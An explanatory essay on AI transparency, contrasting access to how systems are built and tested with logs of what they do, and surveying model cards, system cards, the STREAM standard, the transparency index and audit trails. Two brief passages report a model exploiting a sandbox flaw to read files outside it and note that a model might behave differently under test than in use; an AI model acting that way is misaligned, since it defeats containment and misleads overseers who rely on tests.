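# Transparency for AI systems: access to how they are built and tested, and records of what they do

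## Two meanings of transparency: seeing the process and recording the behaviour

Transparency in AI means that people with a stake in an AI system can get the information they need about it. This definition, which is close to the one in *AI in financial services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), leaves open which information, for whom and why. Some people want to see how the developers designed, trained and tested the system, so that they can agree it is sound before relying on it. Others want a record of what the system did in use, so that when it fails, someone can find the failure, explain it and learn from it. Both groups ask for "transparency", but a company can give one group all the information it wants without giving the other any.

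### How a model is built, and what happens when it runs

Most current AI systems are built on a model, which is a very large set of numbers together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the numbers by training the model on data rather than writing them by hand. For a language model, the data is an enormous amount of text. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would be slightly better next time. It repeats this a great many times. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or with a scoring procedure that rewards good answers and finished tasks.

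Testers check the trained model on tasks held back from training, because a model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. They also try to provoke bad behaviour. If the results satisfy whoever has the authority to decide, the company releases a version, often with instructions, filters and limits that matter as much as the model itself. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, notes that developers usually repeat some of these stages. A document about the system may therefore describe a version no longer in use.

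A run is one occasion on which the finished model does a job. For a chatbot, that might be a question and an answer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system, and its run is a loop. The model receives the task and writes some text, which may include a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes again, until it produces a final answer. The transcript is the full text record of one run, including the tool calls and any reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. A log is a broader record, made up of dated entries that software writes automatically across many runs. It can include things that never appear in the text the model handles, such as the version number or a failed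 network request.

An ordinary run doesn't change a model's weights, so the model contains no record of it. Most systems also generate text with some randomness, so running the same input again may not reproduce the behaviour. Unless software records the run as it happens, there may be nothing to examine afterwards.

### Before use and after use

Development access is the ability of people outside the development team to see how the team designed, trained and tested a system. It is needed by people who are about to depend on the system or answer for it, such as a company choosing a supplier, a regulator, or an assessor (a person or body outside the developer that examines a system or the claims about it). They need it before the system is used, and again before any substantial change, to judge whether they have good reason to think the system is suitable for the job.

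A behaviour log is an automatic record of what a system received, did and produced while running. Someone has to decide beforehand to keep the log, but operators, investigators and people who want to contest what the system did to them need it afterwards. They use it to work out what happened and what would have to change to prevent it from happening again.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest academic statement of the difference. It distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe how it actually functioned, and records *about* it, which cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Records about a system include test data, risk assessments and even staff training manuals, and roughly concern what should happen rather than what does.

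The two kinds of record are also made differently. Software can log behaviour automatically, but Chappidi and colleagues point out that some information, such as the reason for a person's action, is recorded only if someone enters it. A development record should contain many such reasons, including why developers chose particular data and tests and why they released the system when they did. It therefore depends much more on people being diligent and candid.

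The two kinds of transparency sometimes overlap. When a tester runs an agent on practice tasks, the transcripts record its behaviour, but they belong with the development evidence because people read them to decide whether to release the system. Logs from a deployed system also make good test cases for the next version.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop, the deployer, uses an agent to handle refunds. A software firm, the provider, built the agent on a language model it licenses from a larger company. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and, if it finds that a refund is due, calls the payment system. It does this well for months, but one day it refunds several hundred customers twice.

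Suppose the provider's test documents describe 2,000 practice requests, on which the agent made the right decision 98% of the time, using a simulated payment system that always answered at once. A careful reader can learn from this that the agent is good at telling valid claims from invalid ones, and that nobody checked what it does when the payment system is slow. The documents might also show whether the design included a cap on refunds per order, whether anyone had listed double payment as a risk, and who approved the release. If the shop had seen them before launch, it could have insisted on the cap or on another round of tests, and the money would not have left its account.

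The documents contain nothing about Tuesday, though, because the provider wrote them months earlier. And several quite different stories fit the facts:

- The payment system was slow to reply, the agent treated the silence as a failure and sent the request again, and both payments went through.
- Worried customers wrote in twice, and two separate runs each paid once.
- Someone at the shop edited the refund policy on Monday night, and the new wording seemed to call for a second payment.
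- The agent sent one request and the payment company duplicated it, in which case the agent did nothing wrong.

The shop's bank statement shows who received too much, and the agent's final outputs would just read "refund issued" twice. The behaviour log is needed to tell these explanations apart, because it records how many payment requests the agent sent for each order, the run in which it sent them, the reply it received and the policy text in force at the time. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on an agent that can send messages and modify files, sets much the same standard. After a wrong action, people should be able to determine what context the agent used, which step introduced the problem and how the outcome came about. The paper adds that this usually requires structured records of the whole execution, because final outputs alone are not enough.

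Suppose the log confirms that the payment system was slow. The shop now knows that the payment system should ignore a second request for the same refund. To find out why the provider released the agent without testing for delays, the shop has to go back to the development records. Even those may not settle whether the release was reasonable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on software engineering with agents, distinguishes how things relate, which organisations track with ticket keys and build numbers, from whether the evidence at the time justified the step. A build number can lead the shop from the release to the test report, but someone must then judge whether 2,000 requests to a payment system that never stalled were enough.

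### One word for two requests

The European Commission's expert group asked for records of how a system is developed and what it does under a single heading. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) make transparency one of seven requirements and offer traceability as a means to it. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a guidance page from an EU-funded project, sets out the traceability requirement. Developers should document the datasets, the gathering and labelling of data, and the algorithms "to the best possible standard". They should also document the system's decisions, so that people can identify why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes.

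In its 2020 checklist, the group turned this into questions for developers about whether they can trace which data the system used for a certain decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether they log decisions adequately. But its glossary defines traceability only as the ability to track "the journey of a data input" through sampling, labelling, processing and decision making. That definition works for a credit-scoring model, which takes in a row of data and returns a number, but it works poorly for an agent with access to a payment system.

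Ostmann and Dorobantu, writing about banks and insurers, divide transparency differently. They define process transparency as access to information about a system's design, development and deployment. They define system transparency as access to its operational logic: which inputs it relies on, how it turns them into outputs, and under what conditions it would give a particular result. This makes system transparency closer to explainability than to behaviour logging. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a machine-learning course page that follows their scheme, gives the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what data about them the system used. It classes that data as process information, so most of what a behaviour log holds also falls under process transparency.

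Their scheme does separate four things that a plain two-way split does not. For any stage in a system's life, a person can ask for the substance (the test results), the procedure (how the testers got them), the governance (who was answerable) or the system's adherence to some standard. The provider of the refund agent could publish the agent's 98% test result and disclose none of the rest.

*Outlining Traceability* (2021), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, added the connection between the two kinds of record. In his account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, and also how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. In the shop's case, the log entry for a double payment would carry a version number, which would lead to a release decision, and from there to a test report and a statement of what the agent was for. With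 these links, an investigator could trace one customer's double payment back to the meeting where somebody decided that slow payments did not need a test.

Usage since then has varied. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists development and testing, operation, and users' behaviour as separate things to trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the combined sense, in which people reconstruct the artifacts, configurations and decisions that produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The OpenClaw paper uses the word mainly for the run itself, which is understandable because the system can delete files.

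### Explaining the model, and Bryson's objection

Explainability is separate from both kinds of transparency and concerns why the model's internal workings produced a particular output. The shop's log can show that the agent got no reply and sent the payment again. Explaining the model would mean finding what inside it made it repeat the request instead of checking the account first. A reasoning trace may help, but it is also output from the model and can be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what caused the action.

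The expert group conceded in its 2020 checklist that such an explanation is not always possible. For these "black boxes" it proposed other measures, including traceability and auditability. This makes records seem like a fallback, but Joanna Bryson puts them first in her 2019 blog post *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*.

Bryson, who works on AI ethics, wrote the post after a panel at which the physicist Steve Hsu argued that deep explanation is impossible for AI, since nobody knows what every weight (each of the model's numbers) does in a deep neural network. Bryson replied that nobody needs to know, just as an auditor can check a bank's accounts without mapping its employees' synapses. For commercial AI, she would require an explanation of the human actions that led to a system being released and sold, or run as a service. She argues that the law can hold only humans accountable,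 and that their actions can be recorded however opaque the model is. She also wants most commercial AI to allow people to work out which inputs led to which outputs, either by varying the inputs (for example, to test whether a slightly younger applicant would have got a loan) or by keeping logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder. She treats seeing exactly how the system works as a further category, and would let vendors decide how much of that to provide, as long as they remain accountable for what their systems do.

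That list includes development access and behaviour logs as separate items, and explaining the model is the optional one. Kroll (2018) had argued similarly in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that whoever deploys a system has decided it is adequate for some purpose, and that others can demand the reasons for that decision. Kroll also distrusts explanations of individual behaviours, which may be "just-so" stories that lend credence to a wrong account. His example is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may well correlate with income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll expects critical evaluation and validation to rule out such a model.

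This argument is very strong on the question of responsibility. If the shop wants its money back from the provider, the useful evidence is that the provider never tested for slow payments, and examining the model's internals would add little.

This kind of transparency is less useful for repair and prediction. A bank's accounts record transactions under rules that somebody wrote, whereas the refund agent's tendency to repeat a payment came out of training. The developers could keep a complete and honest record of everything they did and still be unable to tell the shop where else the same tendency will turn up. Bryson partly concedes this when she says that developers who understand all the components of their system may be better able to maintain and debug it. Suppose an agent makes a duplicate payment once in every 10,000 runs, with nothing unusual in the inputs. A test of 2,000 requests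 has about an 82% chance of missing the fault. The log will record the duplicate payment when it happens, but not its cause. The shop can cap refunds to stop losing money, but it still won't know what else the agent might do. The problem would be worse if a model behaved differently under test than at work, because the test documents could then be accurate but misleading.

People affected by a system's decisions may also want both kinds of transparency. The Alan Turing Institute's teaching page *Transparency and Explainability* includes both demands in its definition, which says that people should be able to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context, and that both the process and the outcome should be justifiable. PyKale's course page likewise says that fully understanding a particular decision requires system logic as well as process information. A loan applicant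 who sees the input data can spot a mistake in it, but may also want to know how a 3% pay rise would affect their chances, an example from PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*. Bryson can fairly reply that varying the inputs answers this question without looking inside the system. PyKale's warning that explainability methods can give a false sense of understanding supports Kroll's position.

Bryson also compares deep explanation to worrying about whether a table's molecules will hold together when someone sets down a plate. The comparison seems right for single weights. But there are levels of description between one weight and the decision to release a product, and much research on explaining models works at those levels. Someone investigating a collapsed table would also look at an intermediate level, such as the glue. Her argument is strongest as a view about what to require first,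 because a provider can record its own decisions for any model but often cannot reliably explain the model's internals.

### Auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also separates transparency from auditability, which people tend to confuse with it. The paper defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. It calls a system auditable if independent people can evaluate it systematically against predefined standards, whether or not the system is inherently transparent or explainable. Such an evaluation requires documentation, traceable data and access to logs, among other things. The expert group had already placed auditability under accountability, apart from transparency, and its checklist adds that an auditable system's business model and intellectual property need not be public.

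The provider of the refund agent could publish a long report and still be impossible to audit, because it had deleted the logs or because no one had decided what standard a refund agent should meet. It could also publish nothing but still let an auditor examine everything under a confidentiality agreement.

Verma and colleagues define auditability independently of explainability, but later in the chapter they call the lack of explainability in black-box models a significant barrier to auditing. Both can be true, depending on the standard being checked. To check that the agent never refunds an order twice, an auditor needs the log and the shop's order records. Checking that it never treats customers differently because of their surnames is harder, and the auditor will at least want to change the surnames and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Verma and colleagues also point out that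 developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, so the records an auditor needs may not exist.

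## Documents that describe how a model was built and tested

Developers mostly use three kinds of document to describe their work to outsiders. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a trained model, and a system card describes a released product, including its safeguards and the results of its safety tests. Researchers and companies created these formats, but the EU AI Act also requires technical documentation for some systems. The people who did the work usually write these documents themselves.

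### Datasheets for datasets

Machine learning had no standard way to document datasets when Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, that every dataset should come with a datasheet. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's sheet covers why the creators made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is and isn't suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions on the sheet, including on whose behalf the creators worked, whether the data sorts people by gender or race, and whether those people knew the data was being collected.

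A datasheet helps a reader judge whether the data resembles the cases the model will handle. Suppose the provider of the refund agent trained it on 50,000 refund conversations from a clothing retailer. A fresh food shop whose customers almost never return anything could quickly see the mismatch from the datasheet, but not from an accuracy figure.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a datasheet should record judgement calls, such as why somebody filled gaps in the data with the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete rows. Otherwise, the next user has to reconstruct the decision from the data's processing history. The paper proposes that organisations keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of their registries.

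### Model cards

Good data does not guarantee a good model, so Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for the model itself. The developer fills in nine sections:

- model details, such as the version, date, licence and an address for questions
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people or the conditions across which performance might vary
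- metrics, including any threshold at which the model's score triggers a decision
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, which are the results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

If the developer can't describe the training data fully, the card should at least show how the data is spread across the factors.

Separate results for each group and condition matter most for judging whether a model is sound, because an average can hide a group for whom it works badly. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains that Mitchell and colleagues wanted these results, results for combinations of groups and conditions, and the reasons for choosing those groups. They meant all this to fit on a page or two. A buyer should be able to tell from it whether the model works well enough for people and conditions like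 their own.

### A card for the refund agent

Here is a short card that the refund agent's provider might write, next to the kind of entries buyers often get. The agent is a system and not just a model, but most of the headings still apply.

| Section | Vague entry | Entry a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Details | Uses a leading language model | Refund agent 2.3, on a named language model fixed at its January version |
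| Intended use | Handles customer refunds | Refunds on orders under 60 days old, in English or Spanish; not for disputed card payments |
| Training data | Diverse customer-service data | 50,000 refund conversations from one clothing retailer, 2023 to 2025 |
| Evaluation data | Extensive internal testing | 2,000 requests by two former refund clerks, none of them in the training data; 1,800 in English and 200 in Spanish |
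| Results | Highly accurate | Right decision on 1,960 of 2,000 (98%; 95% confidence interval 97.3% to 98.5%). Errors: 27 in English (1.5%), 13 in Spanish (6.5%) |
| Conditions | Realistic scenarios | One run per request; simulated payment system that always answered at once |
| Caveats | Performance may vary | No tests with slow or failed payments; no cap on refunds per order |

A shop can use the right-hand column to work out things the provider didn't state. If half its customers write in Spanish, it should expect errors on about 4% of requests, twice the headline rate. The column also shows that the provider tested only 200 Spanish requests, so the true error rate for Spanish could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

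A checkable entry can still be false, because the provider might have miscounted or lied. But the shop can ask for the 2,000 requests and run them again, while it has no way to test a claim like "highly accurate".

Vague entries are common. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that asks AI vendors 23 open-ended questions. One vendor said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", and another reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data. Two reviewers scored the sheets from one to three, and 22 sheets got the lowest score for their descriptions of training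 data. Vendors explained the purpose of their products much better, and 16 sheets got the top score for this.

### System cards

Companies that train the most capable models now usually call their reports system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as descriptions of a system's properties and risk profile. According to the paper, "model card" is the older term and technically refers only to the model, but companies use the two names for much the same thing.

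These documents have grown well beyond a page or two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. About 50 pages assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and 40 cover its capabilities. Other chapters deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful requests, the safety of agents and the model's own welfare. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic states which of the two it used in each test. This matters because tests of Mythos, which has looser safeguards, show what the model can do, while tests of Fable show what the public will encounter.

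Readers can learn a lot from such a card about the dangers the developer looked for, including some unflattering findings. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explains why in a separate risk report. It also disclosed that during external testing the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it.

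The card gives much less detail about what went into the model. The passage on training data and process is less than a page long. It mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, but gives no sizes or proportions and names no dataset. That isn't enough information to fill in most of a datasheet. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself.

System cards, like other long documents, contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures labeled Mythos instead of Fable in three sections, as well as the setting at which Fable had done best on one test. The dated list of changes at the front is useful because it shows anyone who had already relied on the card what to revise.

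None of this would have warned the shop about double refunds. The company that licenses out the language model knows nothing about the shop's payment system, and its 200 pages describe the model before the provider added tools and instructions. The shop also needs the provider's own card, which may be a single page or may not exist.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a test

Even in its better column, the refund agent's card doesn't compare the agent's accuracy with that of trained clerks. If clerks get 99.5% of these decisions right, an agent that gets 98% right makes four times as many mistakes. The card also omits the score that the provider would have treated as a failure.

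The STREAM standard sets out what a report should contain for one kind of test, where the stakes are much higher. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

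- Relevance: what ability the test measures, what kind of misuse it bears on, which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and scoring: how many questions there are, in what format, who or what graded the answers, and how the graders' reliability was established.
- Elicitation, meaning the effort testers made to get the model's best performance: the exact version, the safeguards switched on at the time, and the prompts and tools.
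- Performance: typical scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test and who they were, or some other comparison and the reason for using it.
- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, what it expects of models in the near future, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

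Elicitation, how testers try to draw out a model's abilities, is easy to overlook. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards made it refuse, or that the testers prompted it badly. The score alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters a great deal once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

A report earns a full point for meeting a criterion completely, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the criterion on interpreting scores, the minimum is to state whether the test could be strong evidence either way. Full credit requires score ranges, a justification for them, and a statement of whether the testers chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which science students without specialist training score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that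 scores below 60% on such an easy test almost certainly lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of expert skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A reader who saw only a score of 65% could not tell that the evidence was weak.

STREAM requires all the information to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in somebody else's paper. Developers may leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A badly flawed test can get full marks if the report contains enough for an expert to see the flaws, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

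In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria they counted. Reports met another eight only in part, and none met the other seven. For example, no report gave a sample question, fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or specified what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

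They also worked through three cases in which a missing detail changed what a reader would conclude:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and a reader could see that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model turned out to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to be plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had sat a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)
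- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about virology experiments, which looks like no progress. The questions had one correct choice each. When SecureBio, the test's developer, required the models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference, since SecureBio published its recommended method afterwards.
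- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons. Without an example, nobody outside could tell whether the questions asked for facts that anyone can look up or for real planning.

The three authors helped write STREAM, the standard they used to assess the reports, and it didn't exist when the companies wrote them. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report in 2025 was probably worse.

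In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale. They assembled a database of more than 100,000 published test results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the wording of the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported one, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some settings may have been lost when other people converted the results into the database's common format, but many would have to have been lost to lower the 96.5% figure substantially.

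### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

While STREAM deals with single tests, the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition in December 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which the company had disclosed enough. The 34 upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what they use it for, and what the company does about misuse.

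The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their own disclosures, and the team compiled reports for six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

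| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | company |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | index team |
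| Mistral | 18 | −37 | index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | index team |
| xAI | 14 | new | index team |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, which the paper's abstract rounds down to 40. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the team rewrote most of the indicators. Fifty-five are new, 36 are modified versions of old ones and nine are unchanged. Many are also stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

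The mix of companies changed too. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the others, partly because they could reveal things no outsider would have found, and perhaps also because secretive companies don't volunteer. Thirty percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

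The individual cases are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and a change of author can't explain the drop because Meta wrote its own report in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also says that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

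Companies disclose the least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the models' effects on society. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used or what the model had cost. Ten companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water. By contrast, every company explained which uses it forbids.

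No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether any of the test results in the cards came from memorized answers. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four published results on risks at the time of release.

Companies have reasons for secrecy. Google told the team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could expose its methods to competitors and help attackers. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. IBM earned every upstream point, which they take as a sign that disclosure is largely each company's choice. That is a reasonable inference, but IBM sells models to businesses that want reassurance about data, and it may have less to lose by revealing its methods than a company competing to build the most capable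 model.

No 2026 edition of the transparency index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey of the field, still relies on the 2025 result. Some disclosure laws have taken effect since the 2025 edition, so its scores may no longer describe the companies well. Like STREAM, the transparency index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are better or safer than anyone else's.

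### What model cards leave out

The index covers large companies. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) looked at ten model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five described models that were popular on the site in early 2025. They compared the cards with a list of 43 things that a model's documentation ought to explain, which they drew up from 26 sets of ethical guidelines and three documentation formats.

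All ten cards explained something about the quality of the data, the testing and the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model. The cards rarely covered protection against attacks or the privacy of people in the training data, and the study found that developers tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' control over the system. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers neglect ethics partly because the original format, by Mitchell and colleagues, left the idea vague and put it near the end of the form.

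Ten cards are too few to support percentages, and the study recorded only whether a topic was present, so a single sentence about risk counted the same as a careful analysis. A card with all 43 items could therefore be as vague throughout as the left-hand column of the refund agent's card. Making the form longer doesn't make the entries more specific, and it can give readers more vague text to get through.

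### Whether anyone can use the documents

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more basic objection in a 2018 article, *Seeing without Knowing*. They argued that seeing a system is different from understanding it, and that disclosure does little to hold anyone responsible if the people who receive the information have no power to act on it. Neither opposed documentation, and Crawford co-wrote the datasheets proposal.

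In a study of vendors' fact sheets, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, about half vendors and half public officials. Both groups acknowledged that government agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. One official didn't want technical detail at all, only an explanation of how the product would solve the problem. A coalition publishes the completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them as advertising. The coalition's review mainly checked that the sheets were complete. Officials who couldn't judge the contents often relied on security certificates, which show little about whether a model gives right answers.

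The sheets still had some use. One vendor, asked when its product performs poorly, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That is a very poor answer, but an official who reads it knows what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such documents work best as the start of a conversation, followed by tests and outside evaluation.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) reply to the part of the objection about understanding in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the non-profit. They argue that a company should first decide who a report is for and what decision it will inform. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer, but they probably mean little to an investor, who wants to know where the serious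 risks are and who on the board is responsible for them. No single report can serve everyone. They also want companies to publish on a regular schedule and use the same methods every year, so that readers can compare one report with the last. The index lost much of this comparability when its measures changed.

Reuel and colleagues have built a database that holds one record of each test result and displays it differently to researchers and policy readers, so nobody has to write two reports that might become inconsistent.

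Some evidence also suggests that companies disclose more when their readers can use the information. The three highest scorers in the index all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on the model's risks themselves. But Amazon, which they also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39, so demanding customers are not enough on their own.

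Readers don't have to understand everything themselves. Few people could have worked out that o3 had improved on a virology test when the original results showed no change. SecureBio was able to because it had designed the test and could rerun both models. Once it published its scores, anyone could compare 44% with 35%. For highly technical evidence, one capable reader who reports publicly may be more useful than a simplified version for everyone.

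Writing for a named audience does much less to help readers who lack the power to act on what they learn. A shop that understands the line about slow payments can insist on another test because it hasn't signed the contract yet, but its customers can't, however clearly someone explains the card. They depend on someone who can both judge the evidence and refuse the product, which in practice means the shop or a regulator.

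## Development records that outsiders can check

Developers write their own model cards, and even a precise entry can be false. The provider of the refund agent might have trained it on some of the 2,000 test requests, tested one version and sold another, or reported a better result than it got. To rule these out, the shop needs records that were made during training and testing and that someone other than the provider can compare with the model.

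Developers already keep many such records, and some sign their model files. Methods for proving what data went into a model, or that a test score is genuine, are still at the research stage.

### A chain from data to release

Ordinary engineering work produces most of the material for these records. Version-control software stores each change to the code as a commit, with an identifier, an author and a date. Experiment trackers store the settings and scores of each training run. Storage tools can keep numbered versions of a dataset. A release usually needs somebody's approval.

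These records become a chain when each one names the records it depends on. The most reliable name for a file is its hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters the file. The refund agent's chain might look like this:

| Record | What it contains | Earlier records it names |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version 7 | 50,000 refund conversations and their hash | none |
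| Training run 41 | Settings, date, hash of the resulting model | Dataset version 7; a code commit; the licensed language model's January version |
| Evaluation run 88 | 1,960 right out of 2,000, with every answer | Hash of the model; version of the 2,000 requests; scoring code |
| Approval 12 | Who agreed to the release, when, and on what conditions | Evaluation run 88 |
| Release 2.3 | Date, hash of the model on sale | Approval 12 |

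An investigator can check these records by working back from the release. If the release and the evaluation list different model hashes, the provider sold a different model from the one it tested. If the approval is dated before the evaluation, someone signed it before seeing the result. An investigator with access to both the training and test conversations can also check whether the test requests appear in the training data.

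Development records often have gaps. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes companies whose records are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Developers' tools also tend not to record who approved a change and why.

### The lifecycle audit trail

The paper, which three computer scientists at Brown University published in January 2026, proposes putting all of this into one dated record. It covers five stages:

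- Pretraining: the sources, licences and filtering of the data, the training configuration and the test results, along with permission to start the run and any exceptions for particular sources.
- Choice of a base model: its exact version, where the company got it and on what terms, who owns the project, and which uses are out of scope.
- Adaptation and testing: dataset versions, settings, prompts, tools and scores, and the decision that the system is ready.
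- Deployment: which version went live, where, with what instructions and safeguards, and who may change it or roll it back.
- Operation: usage, monitoring results, incidents and repairs, and the approval of each update.

Small pieces of code called emitters send an entry to the trail when events occur, such as the start of a training run or a change to the live settings. People add their decisions to the same trail, including approvals, waivers (permission to skip a normal control, within limits of time or scope) and attestations (formal statements about matters such as licensing). Each decision has an owner, a reason and references to supporting documents. Technical entries and decisions use the same identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so one search returns both in date order. The trail only accepts additions, and software links each entry to the previous one so that later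 tampering can be detected.

If the provider of the refund agent had kept such a trail, an auditor could look up every entry for release 2.3 and find that a named manager had waived the tests for slow payments until March. A company can also use the trail to enforce rules, such as blocking any deployment without a recorded approval.

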